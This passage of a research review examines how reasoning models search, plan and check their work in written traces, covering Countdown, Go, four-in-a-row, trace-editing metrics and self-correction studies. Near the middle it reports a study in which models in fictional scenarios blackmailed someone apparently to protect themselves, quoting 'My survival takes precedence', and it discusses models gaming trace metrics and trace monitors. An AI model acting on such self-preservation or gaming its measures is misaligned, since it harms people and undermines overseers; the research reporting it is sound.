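Fang and colleagues report that a simple classifier predicted correctness for up to 89 percent of coding traces. Such a figure depends heavily on how often the model is right. DeepSeek-R1 solved 94 percent of the basic problems on one of their three benchmarks, so always predicting success would have been 94 percent accurate there. The classifier's features included word counts and expressions of success as well as the shape of the tree.

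A subtler problem with the studies that have the strongest-looking results is that a measure can be close to the outcome it predicts. In Zeng and colleagues' data, a classifier using the six measures was correct 92 percent of the time in predicting whether answers to mathematics problems were right, against 69 percent for always choosing the more common outcome. Nearly all of the classifier's information came from the success rate, but when a trace has only one attempted solution, that rate is 100 percent if the solution is right and 0 if it is wrong.

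Bai and colleagues' score for search efficiency has a similar overlap. It combines the share of effort wasted on wrong first moves (*W*), whether the correct move came first (*F*, 1 or 0), and a rank term for how late it came (*R*):

efficiency = 100 × (0.5 × (1 − *W*) + 0.3 × *F* + 0.2 × (1 − *R*))

If *R* is 0 for a move tried first, a trace that tries the correct move first and spends 60 percent of its effort elsewhere scores 70. The answer counts as right when the model submits that same move, so the score should track accuracy.

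In the Game of 24, which is similar to Countdown but has a fixed target, Zeng's group compared R1 and QwQ-32B with the ordinary models they were built from. A single attempt was about as likely to succeed in the reasoning models as in the ordinary ones. The reasoning models solved more puzzles because they made more attempts, and more varied ones, within a single trace. This is consistent with training that mainly taught persistence. When the researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning on the same game, its jumps between attempts grew longer. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on mathematics made shorter jumps and more accurate attempts. Training thus changed exploration differently depending on what each task rewarded, though the two models also differed in size.

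Trees also allow two of the six tests of search. The first is whether a model avoids returning to candidates it has refuted. Every model that Zeng and colleagues examined sometimes failed this test by working out the same solution twice, though some of these repeats may have been sensible rechecks, which the measure can't distinguish from lapses. The second is whether effort grows with difficulty. In the Go study, Kimi-K2.5 had to find the move without a list of options on problems rated easy, medium and hard. Its accuracy fell from 27.8 to 11.0 to 4.4 percent, but its trees stayed almost the same size, averaging 24.7, 26.2 and 26.8 nodes. R1's trees shrank slightly. Neither model passed this test, which is fairly clean because the problems all had the same form. However, Kimi's traces already ran to about 30,000 tokens on the easy problems, so it may have had little room to write more.

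KataGo, a Go program that combines a neural network with an explicit tree search, solved 49 percent of the easy problems without options. A plain tree search with the same budget of 200 trial lines solved 5 percent. Most of the language models scored between these two, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 65 percent and GLM-4.6V only 2.4 percent. On the hard problems, KataGo solved more than 40 percent, and the best language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 19 percent.

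### Looking ahead in four-in-a-row

A large tree may still have no effect on the decision. Chen and colleagues tested this with four-in-a-row, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces anywhere on a 4-by-9 board and the first to line up four wins. The game is much rarer in text than chess or Go, so a model is less likely to have memorized good moves. Psychologists had also modeled how people plan in it.

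The researchers ran a tournament of 27 models in which every pair played four games, for a total of 1,404 games. Thirteen of the models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, returned only summaries of their reasoning, so the analysis covers the other 14, which produced 9,696 full traces over 1,092 games.

GPT-5 turned each trace into a tree of the moves the model had explicitly considered, the opponent's possible replies to each, the model's answers to those, and so on. Models with larger trees won more often. GPT-OSS-120B played at two reasoning-effort settings, and the higher one produced both larger trees and more wins. Since nothing else about the model changed, this is good evidence that longer deliberation helped it play better.

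The extra deliberation seems to have helped by adding candidate first moves. The deepest line in a tree averaged 1.78 moves across the models, counting each player's move separately, and the model that looked furthest ahead averaged 3.48. Estimates for people in the same game range from 4 to 6 and rise with skill. In a regression on the number of first moves considered and the depth of lookahead, only the number of first moves predicted the win rate (*p* = 0.0025, versus *p* = 0.82 for depth).

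The comparison with people is rough because Chen's group measured the models' depth from their written reasoning, while the earlier researchers inferred people's depth from the moves they played. A person thinking aloud would probably leave out many of the continuations that researchers infer from their moves.

### Four rules for choosing a move

In their more telling analysis, Chen and colleagues examined how the contents of the tree led to the move. They scored every board position with a formula that adds points for pieces near the center and for unblocked twos, threes and fours in a row, and subtracts points for the opponent's. They then compared four rules for choosing a move from these scores.

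Suppose a trace considers two moves. Move A leads to a position that scores 5, but the opponent's best reply leaves −1. Move B leads to a position that scores 3, and the best reply leaves 2. The myopic rule looks only at the position right after each move and picks A. The full-tree rule passes the value of the deepest positions back up the tree, assuming that each side plays its best move, and picks B. The discounted rule mixes the two, giving weight γ to what comes later:

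*V*(A) = (1 − γ) × 5 + γ × (−1) = 5 − 6γ

*V*(B) = (1 − γ) × 3 + γ × 2 = 3 − γ

The two values are equal when γ = 0.4. The rule selects A when γ is lower and B when it is higher. The fourth rule does not use the trace and scores every legal move, so it might select a move C that does not appear in the trace.

Each rule gives a move a probability proportional to e raised to the value it assigns that move, so researchers can compare how well the rules predict the model's actual moves. In the example, the myopic rule gives A a probability of 88 percent and the full-tree rule gives it 5 percent. If the model plays A, that one move is strong evidence for the myopic rule over the full-tree rule.

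For all 13 models with enough data, the myopic rule predicted the moves better than the full-tree rule. On turns where only one of the two was right, it was the myopic rule 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. The fitted γ was near zero for every model. The rules that used the trees still did better than the rule that ignored the trace. That advantage was largest for models that considered few moves, where any move considered was already likely to be chosen.

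The fitting procedure could have favored the simpler rule even if that rule was wrong. To check, Chen's group generated artificial moves from each rule and fitted both rules to them. The procedure identified the correct rule for 12 of the 13 models, and the exception had only 211 moves. The group also replaced the scoring formula with a more general one that made no assumption about which patterns matter. The myopic rule still predicted better for every model, but γ was no longer near zero for some of them. It was 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B on medium effort, 0.21 for the same model on high effort and 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2. With γ at 0.44, the player in the example would favor B, but only by 55 to 45. So a few models may give some weight to positions further ahead.

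Myopic play is also less of a handicap in this game than it sounds. The score after a model's own move already counts the opponent's open threes, so a myopic player can see that it needs to block. The models that weighted the opponent's threats more heavily won more often. A player can do well at four-in-a-row by noticing threats, so lookahead has less to add.

### Cutting branches out of the trace

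The fits are correlations, so Chen and colleagues also edited traces from three of the models. Claude Opus 4.7 labeled each paragraph by its role, the candidate move it belonged to and the moves it simulated. The researchers then deleted some of the paragraphs, gave each model its shortened trace, and had it choose a move immediately. They counted how often the move changed. Each cell gives one figure per model.

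| Paragraphs missing from the trace | Branch of the chosen move | Largest branch of another move |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision and the whole branch | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| The same, but with paragraphs that simulate only first moves put back | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| The same, but with paragraphs that simulate only the opponent's replies also put back | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

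Deleting only the final decision from the trace changed at most 2.1 percent of moves. Deleting the branch for the chosen move changed the move much more often. Restoring the trace's text about the first move itself almost always brought back the original choice, and adding the opponent's replies made little difference. Chen's group concludes that the written reasoning influences the move, but through its shallowest part.

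This is strong evidence that the trace matters and somewhat weaker evidence that the lookahead doesn't. Paragraphs that simulate only first moves can include the verdict that ends a branch, such as a remark that a move looks strong. A model might reach that verdict by looking ahead, and then no longer need the deeper lines once it had written the verdict down. The experiment shows that the model can do without the deeper text when it chooses a move, but not whether that text shaped the verdict during writing. The case against such an influence rests on the fits.

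Deleting a branch also removes most mentions of the move, so the large effect may come partly from the model choosing among the moves still on its list. That would be consistent with how much the list mattered for models that considered few candidates.

The traces contain part of a search as classically defined. The models generate candidates and compare them, and the comparison affects what they play. But they fail to pass values back from later positions, which is the test that best separates planning from choosing the most attractive option. This evidence all comes from one game, which rewards attention to immediate threats. All the models were open-weight except Qwen3-Max, whose traces are public.

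Commercial models hide their reasoning traces, which leaves a gap in the evidence. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) tries to fill it by extracting such traces and drawing trees from them, but cautions that a smaller tree doesn't establish that a model did less computation internally. A model can also search without writing anything. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) describes systems that reverse their answers without producing text, and trees drawn from text would miss such a search.

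### What a written trace can compute

Chen and colleagues suggest three reasons why a model might write out lookahead without using it. Attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, may be unable to pass values back up a tree scattered over a long text. The model may have learned to judge moves by other signs, such as immediate threats. Or its predictions several moves ahead may be too unreliable to use, since errors in imagined positions accumulate. They add that training doesn't penalize deliberation, so unused lookahead can persist. That seems plausible when the reward is for winning or for a correct answer.

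In *Chain-of-Thought Shows the Path to a Tree*, Dutta, Chakrabarty and Das (2026) construct small transformers, the type of network behind language models, that carry out standard search algorithms by writing out their steps. One performs depth-first search, which follows a branch to its end before backtracking, and another performs Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds shortest paths. Both need at most two layers.

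The depth-first search writes one symbol for each move down the tree and another for each return. With U for down and D for back, the tree of the Countdown trace becomes

UUDUDD UUDUDD UUDD

where the three groups are the branches that start with 40 − 14, 40 + 14 and 40 × 14. A program can rebuild the tree exactly from this string. The string has 16 symbols, two for each of the eight edges.

The same paper shows that a four-layer network can compute a tree's Strahler number, a measure of how bushy it is, in 2*n* − 1 written steps for a tree of *n* nodes. A leaf has the number 0, and any other node takes the highest number among its children, plus 1 if at least two children share it. In the Countdown tree, 40 − 14 and 40 + 14 each have two leaves and get 1, while 40 × 14 has only one and gets 0. Two children of the root share the highest number, 1, so the root gets 2. The tree has nine nodes,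 so the network would need 17 steps.

Computing this number means passing values from the leaves up to the root and comparing siblings on the way, a procedure similar in structure to the full-tree rule in four-in-a-row. A transformer that writes down its steps can therefore do this kind of calculation in principle. This counts against the strong claim, which Chen's group attributes to an earlier paper by Kambhampati and colleagues, that generating text token by token cannot support systematic search.

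Dutta and colleagues' construction is weak evidence about what training produces, because a network may be able to represent a procedure that training never finds. They set the parameters directly and used attention that reads one earlier position at a time, whereas real models learn their parameters from data and blend many positions. The maze models that Valmeekam and colleagues trained on hundreds of thousands of search logs still failed on mazes outside the range they were trained on.

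### One long trace or many short ones

Even when search works, a model might use its computation better by writing many short, independent attempts instead of one long trace with dead ends and reversals. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on Countdown with four numbers and on hard Sudoku puzzles, using small models trained from scratch. The backtracking models learned from the full record of a depth-first search, dead ends included, much as in Stream of Search, while the direct models learned from correct solutions only. At test time, a backtracking model wrote a single trace of up to 4,096 tokens. A direct model wrote as many separate solutions as the same computation allowed and passed if any of them was right.

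Independent attempts outperformed backtracking on Countdown, but backtracking did better on Sudoku. Qin's group attributes much of the difference to the depth of the search tree. A simplified problem shows why depth can matter. Suppose a solution requires *d* successive choices between two options, and a wrong choice becomes apparent at the next step. A solver that can backtrack tries at most 2*d* options. One that guesses straight through succeeds with probability (1/2)^*d*, so it needs 2^*d* attempts on average. With three choices, that is 6 options against 8 attempts, and with 20, it is 40 options against more than a million attempts.

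Starting over loses little in Countdown with four numbers, which takes only three operations, but in a hard Sudoku with about 60 empty cells it discards every correct digit. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) prove in *Let Me Think!* that one long trace has an exponential advantage over many short ones in certain problems about whether points in a network are connected. The advantage depends on discovering mistakes early. If every wrong choice were discovered only at the end, a backtracking solver would also have to try full sequences of choices one at a time.

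In Countdown, the backtracking model had other handicaps besides depth. It failed on much the same puzzles as the search program it had copied, and making it larger didn't help, because its training traces solved only 57 percent of puzzles. The direct model usually found a solution within ten attempts. The backtracking model also wrote down steps it could have done internally. When the researchers dropped one intermediate step from its training traces, it performed about as well as the direct model and could still search. Long traces also require more computation per token, since attention's total computation grows with the square of the trace length.

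A program picked out any correct solution the direct models produced, an advantage many users lack. Without a checker, the usual method is a majority vote. If a model is seldom right, the vote will usually select the most common wrong answer, even if one of the attempts is correct. *L1* (2025) reports that voting over short traces was almost always worse than writing one longer trace with the same total number of tokens. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), voting also fell far short of written reasoning on long sequences of simple operations, although the paper notes that voting does well on mathematics. Backtracking is therefore most useful when the problem is deep, mistakes become apparent early, and nobody else will check the answer.

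Qin and colleagues then trained both Countdown models further with GRPO on the same puzzles. The backtracking model improved at every budget and solved nearly 70 percent of the test puzzles, well above the search program it had been trained to imitate. Its mistakes no longer matched the program's, so reward had changed how it searched and not just how reliably it copied. The direct model became much better on its first attempt, solving just over 40 percent, but its attempts became so alike that extra ones added little. Almost all the puzzles it now solved on the first attempt were ones it could solve within 64 attempts before GRPO.

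## What happens when steps are removed or rewritten

In the four-in-a-row experiments, deleting a model's text about its chosen move often changed the move, while deleting its lookahead rarely did. Other researchers have edited traces on mathematics and logic problems to find out which steps affect the answer. A step that seems useless under one kind of edit can seem decisive under another.

### Four kinds of edit

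| Edit | What stays the same | What the model writes anew | Steps it tends to underrate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncating | The question and the trace up to the cut | The answer, immediately | Steps that pay off only later |
| Deleting | All the other steps | Usually just the answer | Steps that other text repeats |
| Altering | All the other steps, or only the earlier ones | Just the answer, or the rest of the trace as well | Steps that confirm a correct result |
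| Resampling | The trace before the step | Everything from that step on | Steps the model simply writes again later |

Truncation forces the model to answer early. If researchers cut the Countdown trace after its fourth failed attempt, 40 + 14 + 20, and the model still answers (40 × 14) / 20, it did not need the written calculation that followed. If it fails, it needed to write something more, though not necessarily that line. Resampling from the same point would instead let the model write new attempts, and most of these traces might still reach 28. The fifth line would then seem unimportant, because the model would have found a solution without those exact words.

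### How much the answer depends on the whole trace

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, used truncation to test whether RLVR makes models rely more on their traces. Suppose a model writes a trace of *T* tokens and then an answer. Let *p*ₖ be the probability it gives that same answer when forced to respond after *k* tokens, and *p*_T the probability after the whole trace. Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) is the average gap between the two:

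CIR = (1/*T*) × Σ JS(*p*ₖ, *p*_T), summed over *k* = 1 to *T*

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here each distribution has two outcomes, the model's final answer or some other answer. With base-2 logarithms, JS is 0 when the final answer has the same probability in both distributions, and 1 when its probability is 0 in one and 1 in the other. For probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, JS is 0.53. The traces below are invented and unrealistically short.

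| Probability of the final answer after each token | CIR |
|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.40 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.27 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.13 |

In the top row, the model would have given the same answer after one token, so the rest of the trace made no difference. The bottom two rows differ only in that one trace continues after the answer is already likely, as it might if the model were checking its work. The extra text halves the score even though the steps that produced the answer are the same. A low CIR can therefore mean either that the trace was irrelevant or that a long confirmation followed a short useful part.

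The companion measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), tests whether a reader could get an answer from the trace alone. Yu and colleagues remove the answer from the trace and give the rest to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two responses match and 0 if they differ. A trace consisting only of "rotate the matrix, then crop it" will usually score 0, because a reader without the question doesn't know which matrix to rotate. They call SR permissive because a trace can leave out necessary steps and still score 1.

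Researchers used RLVR to train an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 40 puzzle and reasoning tasks. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR fell on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. It rose on Countdown, so the experiments on that game may overstate how much models in general come to rely on their traces.

Yu and colleagues also trained models to answer directly, with no trace, to test whether the traces helped. Compared with these models, the models trained to reason were on average about 5 points less accurate on tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, and 18 points more accurate on the other tasks. The agreement between the two tests is good evidence that some of the low-scoring traces were unnecessary.

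CIR and SR rose reliably only on tasks where RLVR raised accuracy by more than 50 points. Across all 40 tasks, the gain in accuracy did not correlate significantly with the change in CIR (0.17), but its correlation with the change in SR was 0.57. Tasks with higher CIR before training also tended to have higher CIR afterward, much as the behaviors a base model already has influence what reinforcement learning can amplify.

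It helped to train the model on examples of good reasoning before RLVR. The researchers chose eight tasks where CIR and SR had been close to zero and fine-tuned the model on traces from OpenAI's o3-mini, without the answers.

| Example traces before RLVR | CIR after RLVR | SR after RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | About 0.18–0.28 | About 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | About 0.4 | About 0.65 |
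| 512 | About 0.4 | About 0.75 |

Accuracy stopped improving at about 30 percent without the examples but reached roughly 50 to 63 percent with the larger sets of them. So writing could help with these tasks, but the model had lacked a useful way to write about them, and rewarding correct answers did not lead it to one.

Adding CIR or SR to the reward also worked without any examples. Training on either one generally raised both, while accuracy stayed about the same as with the ordinary reward. A model might raise its SR by copying the question into its trace, so Yu and colleagues removed paraphrases of the question and rescored the traces, and the gains remained. A model could also game CIR by becoming less able to answer early. If CIR rises while accuracy stays the same, the model depends more on what it writes, so its trace is more informative to a reader, but the model is no better at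 the task.

### Scoring single steps

A score for the whole trace cannot show which steps matter. The True Thinking Score (TTS), which Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, developed, applies to one step at a time. Let *s* be the step, *C* the steps before it, and *y*\* the answer the model gives after its full trace. The researchers make altered versions, *s*′ and *C*′, by slightly changing the numbers. They force an answer immediately after the step and compute

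TTS(*s*) = ½ × ( |P(*y*\* | *C*, *s*) − P(*y*\* | *C*, *s*′)| + |P(*y*\* | *C*′, *s*) − P(*y*\* | *C*′, *s*′)| )

Altering *s* while the earlier steps are intact shows whether the answer needs *s*. Altering it when the earlier steps are also altered shows whether *s* can lead to the answer without them. Earlier studies usually measured only whether a step was needed, so they missed checks that repeat a result by another route. For example, suppose altering a check leaves the probability of the answer at 0.95 when the earlier steps are intact. When the earlier steps contain errors, the probability is 0.70 with a correct check and 0.10 with an altered one. The check has no effect by the older test, but its TTS is 0.30.

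Zhao and colleagues tested three small open reasoning models. On AIME problems, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 averaged a TTS of about 0.03. Only 6.4 percent of its steps scored above 0.3, and 2.3 percent above 0.7. High- and low-scoring steps alternated within the same trace, although later steps scored somewhat higher on average. The distribution was much the same on easier math problems.

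The 2.3 percent figure is small, but a purely redundant check cannot reach the 0.7 threshold under this formula. If the answer doesn't need the check, one of the two differences is zero, and the average of zero and a number no larger than 1 is at most 0.5. The threshold therefore excludes even a perfect second derivation of a correct result. The 6.4 percent figure is less biased against checks, but it is still small.

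Zhao and colleagues report that about 12 percent of the Qwen model's self-verification steps had a TTS below 0.005, as did 21 percent of Nemotron-1.5B's. When the researchers altered the numbers before these checks, the models' correct answers always became wrong, even though the checks could contain enough correct information to recover the answer. The models were evidently ignoring them. Steering the models toward the activations of high-scoring steps made them use the correct check in at most 51 percent of such cases. This is strong evidence that some written checks are decorative steps, though only for a minority of checks in small models.

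The score is less suitable for judging plans. The model has to answer immediately after the step, so a sentence that starts a useful calculation gets no credit for its result. A sentence like "let me try this in decimal" also contains no number to change.

### Sentences that set a plan

Resampling avoids the problem with plans because it lets the model carry out the plan before answering. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) compared resampling with forced answering on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1. The study used one correct and one incorrect trace for each of ten MATH problems that the model solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences. A language model sorted the sentences into categories such as recalling a fact, calculating, stating a plan, or expressing doubt.

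For each sentence, the researchers had the model continue 100 times from just after it and 100 times from just before it. They kept only the continuations from before it that began with a sentence of different meaning, and compared the final answers:

importance = D_KL[ answers after a different sentence ‖ answers after this sentence ]

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions. Suppose we count answers only as right or wrong, and the model is right 60 percent of the time after the sentence and 30 percent after a different one. The importance is then 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.6) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.4), or 0.18.

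Calculations had the largest effects under forced answering, but sentences that stated a plan or expressed doubt mattered more than calculations and recalled facts under resampling. This makes sense if plans largely determine which calculations follow. Once a model has stated a plan to convert a number to decimal, it will usually do the conversion even if a particular line of arithmetic is worded differently.

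For example, in one trace the model has to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It starts from the fact that each hexadecimal digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits. Over sentences 6 to 12, the resampled traces became less and less likely to end correctly. At sentence 13 the model began converting the number to decimal instead, and the chance of a correct answer rose sharply. Forced answering didn't detect this rise, because the model had decided what to calculate but hadn't calculated it yet.

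The model then found that the number is 419,430 in decimal and has 19 binary digits. Because this conflicted with its first result of 20, it rechecked the decimal value and the conversion to binary, then explained that leading zeros don't count. The second method worked as a check does in goal-directed search, because it gave the model an independent result to compare with the first, and the mismatch determined what the model did next.

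The evidence is limited to 20 traces from one distilled model, and Bogdan and colleagues did not formally study error correction. They also excluded sentences written after the model had converged on an answer, so the results provide little evidence about checks at the end of a trace.

A model may restate a plan after researchers remove it, which makes the plan seem less important than it is. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore kept resampling until a sentence's content no longer appeared anywhere later in the trace. They studied four open-weight models in fictional scenarios where the model could blackmail someone, apparently to protect itself. Removing sentences that set out a plan affected the decision more when their content was completely gone. Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" usually disappeared after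 one to four attempts, and removing them had almost no effect. The steps toward blackmail depended much more on the plan than on these statements of what looks like a standing goal.

These studies show that stating a plan affects the answer, but not that the model then follows the plan. In the hexadecimal trace the model did follow its plan, since the 20 sentences after the decision set up and carried out the conversion. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) scores how closely models acting in an environment follow their declared plans. A judge gives 3 points if the model follows its plan almost completely and 0 if it doesn't meaningfully follow it. The score doesn't depend on whether the model succeeds at the task, and if the model explicitly changes its plan, the judge uses the new one.

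Such a score measures agreement between a plan and what follows, but a model that has seen many similar solutions might write the usual plan and then the usual steps, even if the steps didn't depend on the plan. Changing the plan is a better test. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that the models themselves had generated at that point, expressing ideas such as doubt or an alternative option. The text immediately afterward showed a change of plan in 67.4 percent of blackmail cases and 87.4 percent of whistleblowing cases, so the written text evidently helps direct the next steps in these decisions. For subgoals in mathematics, the equivalent test would be to replace "First I need an 8" in a Countdown trace with another feasible target and see whether the model aims for that instead.

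### How often a check corrects something

Most written checks leave the result unchanged. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to label steps in the traces of four open-weight reasoning models on mathematics problems. Reflective steps often made up a third or more of a trace. In Qwen3-8B, 40 to 58 percent of these steps rechecked results already in the trace, and most of the others changed the approach. Roughly 85 to 95 percent of rechecks confirmed the result.

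The models also reflected more on MATH-500 than on AIME, which is harder. This would be expected if reflection were a verbal habit, although the two benchmarks differ in subject and style as well as difficulty.

Long and colleagues then built a system that suppresses rechecks. It compares each new recheck with earlier ones in similar contexts, and if those were mostly unnecessary, it inserts a short instruction to move on. The models used up to 20.3 percent fewer tokens without losing accuracy. This shows that many rechecks are unnecessary, but it doesn't show that checking in general is useless, because the system keeps rechecks where errors are more likely.

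Checks that lead to a correction do seem to help. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used language models to turn 1,260 traces on mathematics, science and argumentation into graphs of connected steps. The reasoning models it studied made about 19 checks per trace on intermediate steps and about 6 on final answers. When a check on an intermediate step led the model to explicitly correct an earlier step, the original step was right 64 percent of the time and its replacement 84 percent. Five percent of the original steps went on to support a correct final answer, compared with 20 percent of the replacements.

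The models had been right in 64 percent of the steps they rejected, so at most 36 percent of the corrections could have repaired an error. Some probably replaced one correct statement with another. The comparison is also observational, because the researchers did not test what would have happened without the corrections. Still, a gain of 20 points is hard to explain if the corrections were only verbal habit.

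The models' expressions of doubt were also somewhat related to whether a step was correct. Steps that a model later approved of were correct 78.1 percent of the time, compared with 66.2 percent when it expressed uncertainty and 45.6 percent when it expressed disapproval. Lee and colleagues found that only 14.4 percent of incorrect steps led to a wrong final answer, and 79.6 percent did not contribute to any final answer. Many errors were on branches the model abandoned, like the miscalculated first attempt in the Countdown trace.

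### Why a check can matter without changing anything

Deleting a check that found no error usually doesn't change the answer, so such a check scores near zero on any test of whether the answer depended on it. The habit of checking could still be very valuable across many problems.

Suppose a solution has ten steps, each with a 95 percent chance of being right, and one wrong step ruins the answer. Without checks, the model is right 0.95^10 of the time, or about 60 percent. Now suppose it checks every step, fixes 80 percent of the errors and never spoils a correct step. Each step is then right 99 percent of the time, and the answer is right 0.99^10 of the time, or about 90 percent. Yet 96 percent of the checks change nothing, because 95 percent of the steps were already correct and the checks miss the errors in another 1 percent.

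Rechecks can therefore be worth making even if 85 to 95 percent of them only confirm an earlier result, as Long's group found. A 150-step trace in which a third of the steps are reflective, and half of those are rechecks, would contain 25 rechecks. If 5 to 15 percent of them corrected something, there would be one to four corrections, which may be enough to make the final answer correct.

A model that confirms correct results isn't necessarily checking them. One that wrote "Yes, that's right" after every result would also confirm the correct ones, and on a trace without errors, nobody could tell it from a model that checks. TTS partly avoids this problem by altering the earlier steps, but it leaves the finished check unchanged. Planting an error and letting the model continue is a fairer test, because the model has to notice the error itself.

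### Planting errors in the trace

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the reasoning of four open models. GPT-5 wrote one error for each problem in GSM8K and the harder MATH-500, and the models continued from there. The researchers recorded separately whether the reasoning reached the right conclusion and whether the answer written after it was right.

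Three models distilled from R1, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, corrected the error within the trace in fewer than 6 percent of GSM8K cases. In another 55 to 78 percent, the trace reached a wrong conclusion but the model then gave the right answer. Qwen3-4B recovered within the trace much more often, in 42.7 percent of GSM8K cases and 81.9 percent of MATH-500 cases. It recovered only after the trace in another 20.1 percent of GSM8K cases and 10.8 percent of MATH-500 cases.

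*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) compares recovery from planted errors with normal performance, which makes the harm from an error clearer. Without planted errors, Qwen3-4B answered 96.0 percent of GSM8K and 98.3 percent of MATH-500 problems correctly. With them, it kept about 65 percent of its normal performance on GSM8K and 94 percent on MATH-500. It recovered better on the harder benchmark, so being able to solve a problem does not by itself determine whether the model will correct an error in it.

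Phan and colleagues call the recoveries after the trace a hidden ability to detect errors. The effect persisted on newly written problems, which is evidence against memorized answers. It also persisted when the researchers hid the question after the trace, which is evidence against the models ignoring the trace and solving the problem again. But there may also be a simpler explanation: a model that writes its solution out again in the final response may calculate 3 + 4 correctly the second time without ever noticing that the trace had it wrong. In either case, the written deliberation had failed to correct the error in the great majority of the distilled models' traces.

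Other kinds of planted text are even more damaging. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, inserted whole lines of reasoning that were incorrect, about a different problem, or empty of content. Distilled models of 7 to 70 billion parameters could usually identify an irrelevant thought when asked about it directly, but tended to continue it when it appeared in their own trace. Larger models were more vulnerable than smaller ones to short irrelevant passages. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped a great deal with incorrect reasoning, but the models still did much worse than when they solved the problem from scratch. The incorrect passages often ended in a final answer, so the models had to reject an apparently complete solution.

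The difference between recognizing a mistake and correcting it also appears in models that have had no reasoning training. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own response, and measured

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's text) / (accuracy with the error in the user's text)

A model that recovers from 80 percent of the user's errors but only 20 percent of its own has a blind spot of 75 percent, which is the relative drop between the two rates. The average over 14 open models was 64.5 percent. Among Anthropic's earlier commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku had a blind spot of 52.5 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 had one of 41.4 percent.

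Appending the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3 percent, without further training. Tsui attributes the problem to the models' fine-tuning data. The typical example in the ordinary datasets he examined contained no words such as "wait" or "however", compared with 30 and 170 in two large collections of reasoning traces. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of error correction reduced the blind spot by 76.0 percent. The effect of "Wait" is the most direct evidence that a verbal habit can have a real function, because adding one word led the models to make corrections they were already capable of.

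Planted errors, however, probably make models look better at correcting mistakes than they are, because a model's own errors are harder for it to correct. When Tsui presented models' own errors to them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent. In Phan and colleagues' runs without planted errors, the model gave a right answer after a wrong trace in at most 1.9 percent of cases. A model would often make its own mistakes again, but it would almost never make a planted one such as 3 + 4 = 6. Planted text may also look out of place. In Macar and colleagues' scenarios, models often ignored or quickly overwrote handwritten insertions, which had much smaller and less consistent effects than sentences the model had produced itself.

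Training on artificial errors does not necessarily teach models to correct themselves. It failed to do so in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), even when the artificial errors covered the plausible mistakes. Knowing where the mistake is may not be enough either. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026), four open-weight models without reasoning training solved fewer than 40 percent of problems even after researchers pointed out the error's location. Inserted text expressing low confidence did steer the models away from wrong paths, and the study concludes that their main weakness is noticing errors while writing. The low success rate suggests that repairing errors is also a serious difficulty.

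## Whether the answer is settled before the deliberation ends

Deleting a step can show whether the answer depended on it, but not when the model arrived at the answer. The Countdown model, for example, might have found its solution internally before writing its first failed attempt. Two research groups looked for such cases by comparing a model's internal activations with what it had written so far.

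### Three ways to detect an early answer

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two open-weight models, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. At successive points in each trace, they tried three ways of predicting the model's final answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

| Method | How it works | What it draws on |
|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | A small classifier, trained on other traces, weighs the activations of all tokens so far and gives each answer option a probability | Internal activations |
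| Forced answering | The researchers cut the trace and make the model choose an option at once | The model itself |
| Monitor | Gemini 2.5 Flash reads the text so far and names the option the model seems to be heading for, or reports that it can't tell | The written text |

A probe could in principle learn to answer the questions itself instead of detecting the model's answer. To test this, the researchers trained an identical probe on random labels. It was right 28 percent of the time, close to chance for four options, compared with 88 percent for the real probe on R1. A simpler probe that looked at one token at a time was right only 32 percent of the time, so the information is not present in every token.

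The monitor was instructed to report that it couldn't tell whenever the text gave no clear direction, which explains some of its delay. But the instructions were the same for every question, so they cannot easily explain a difference in delay between easy and hard questions.

### Recall questions and hard questions

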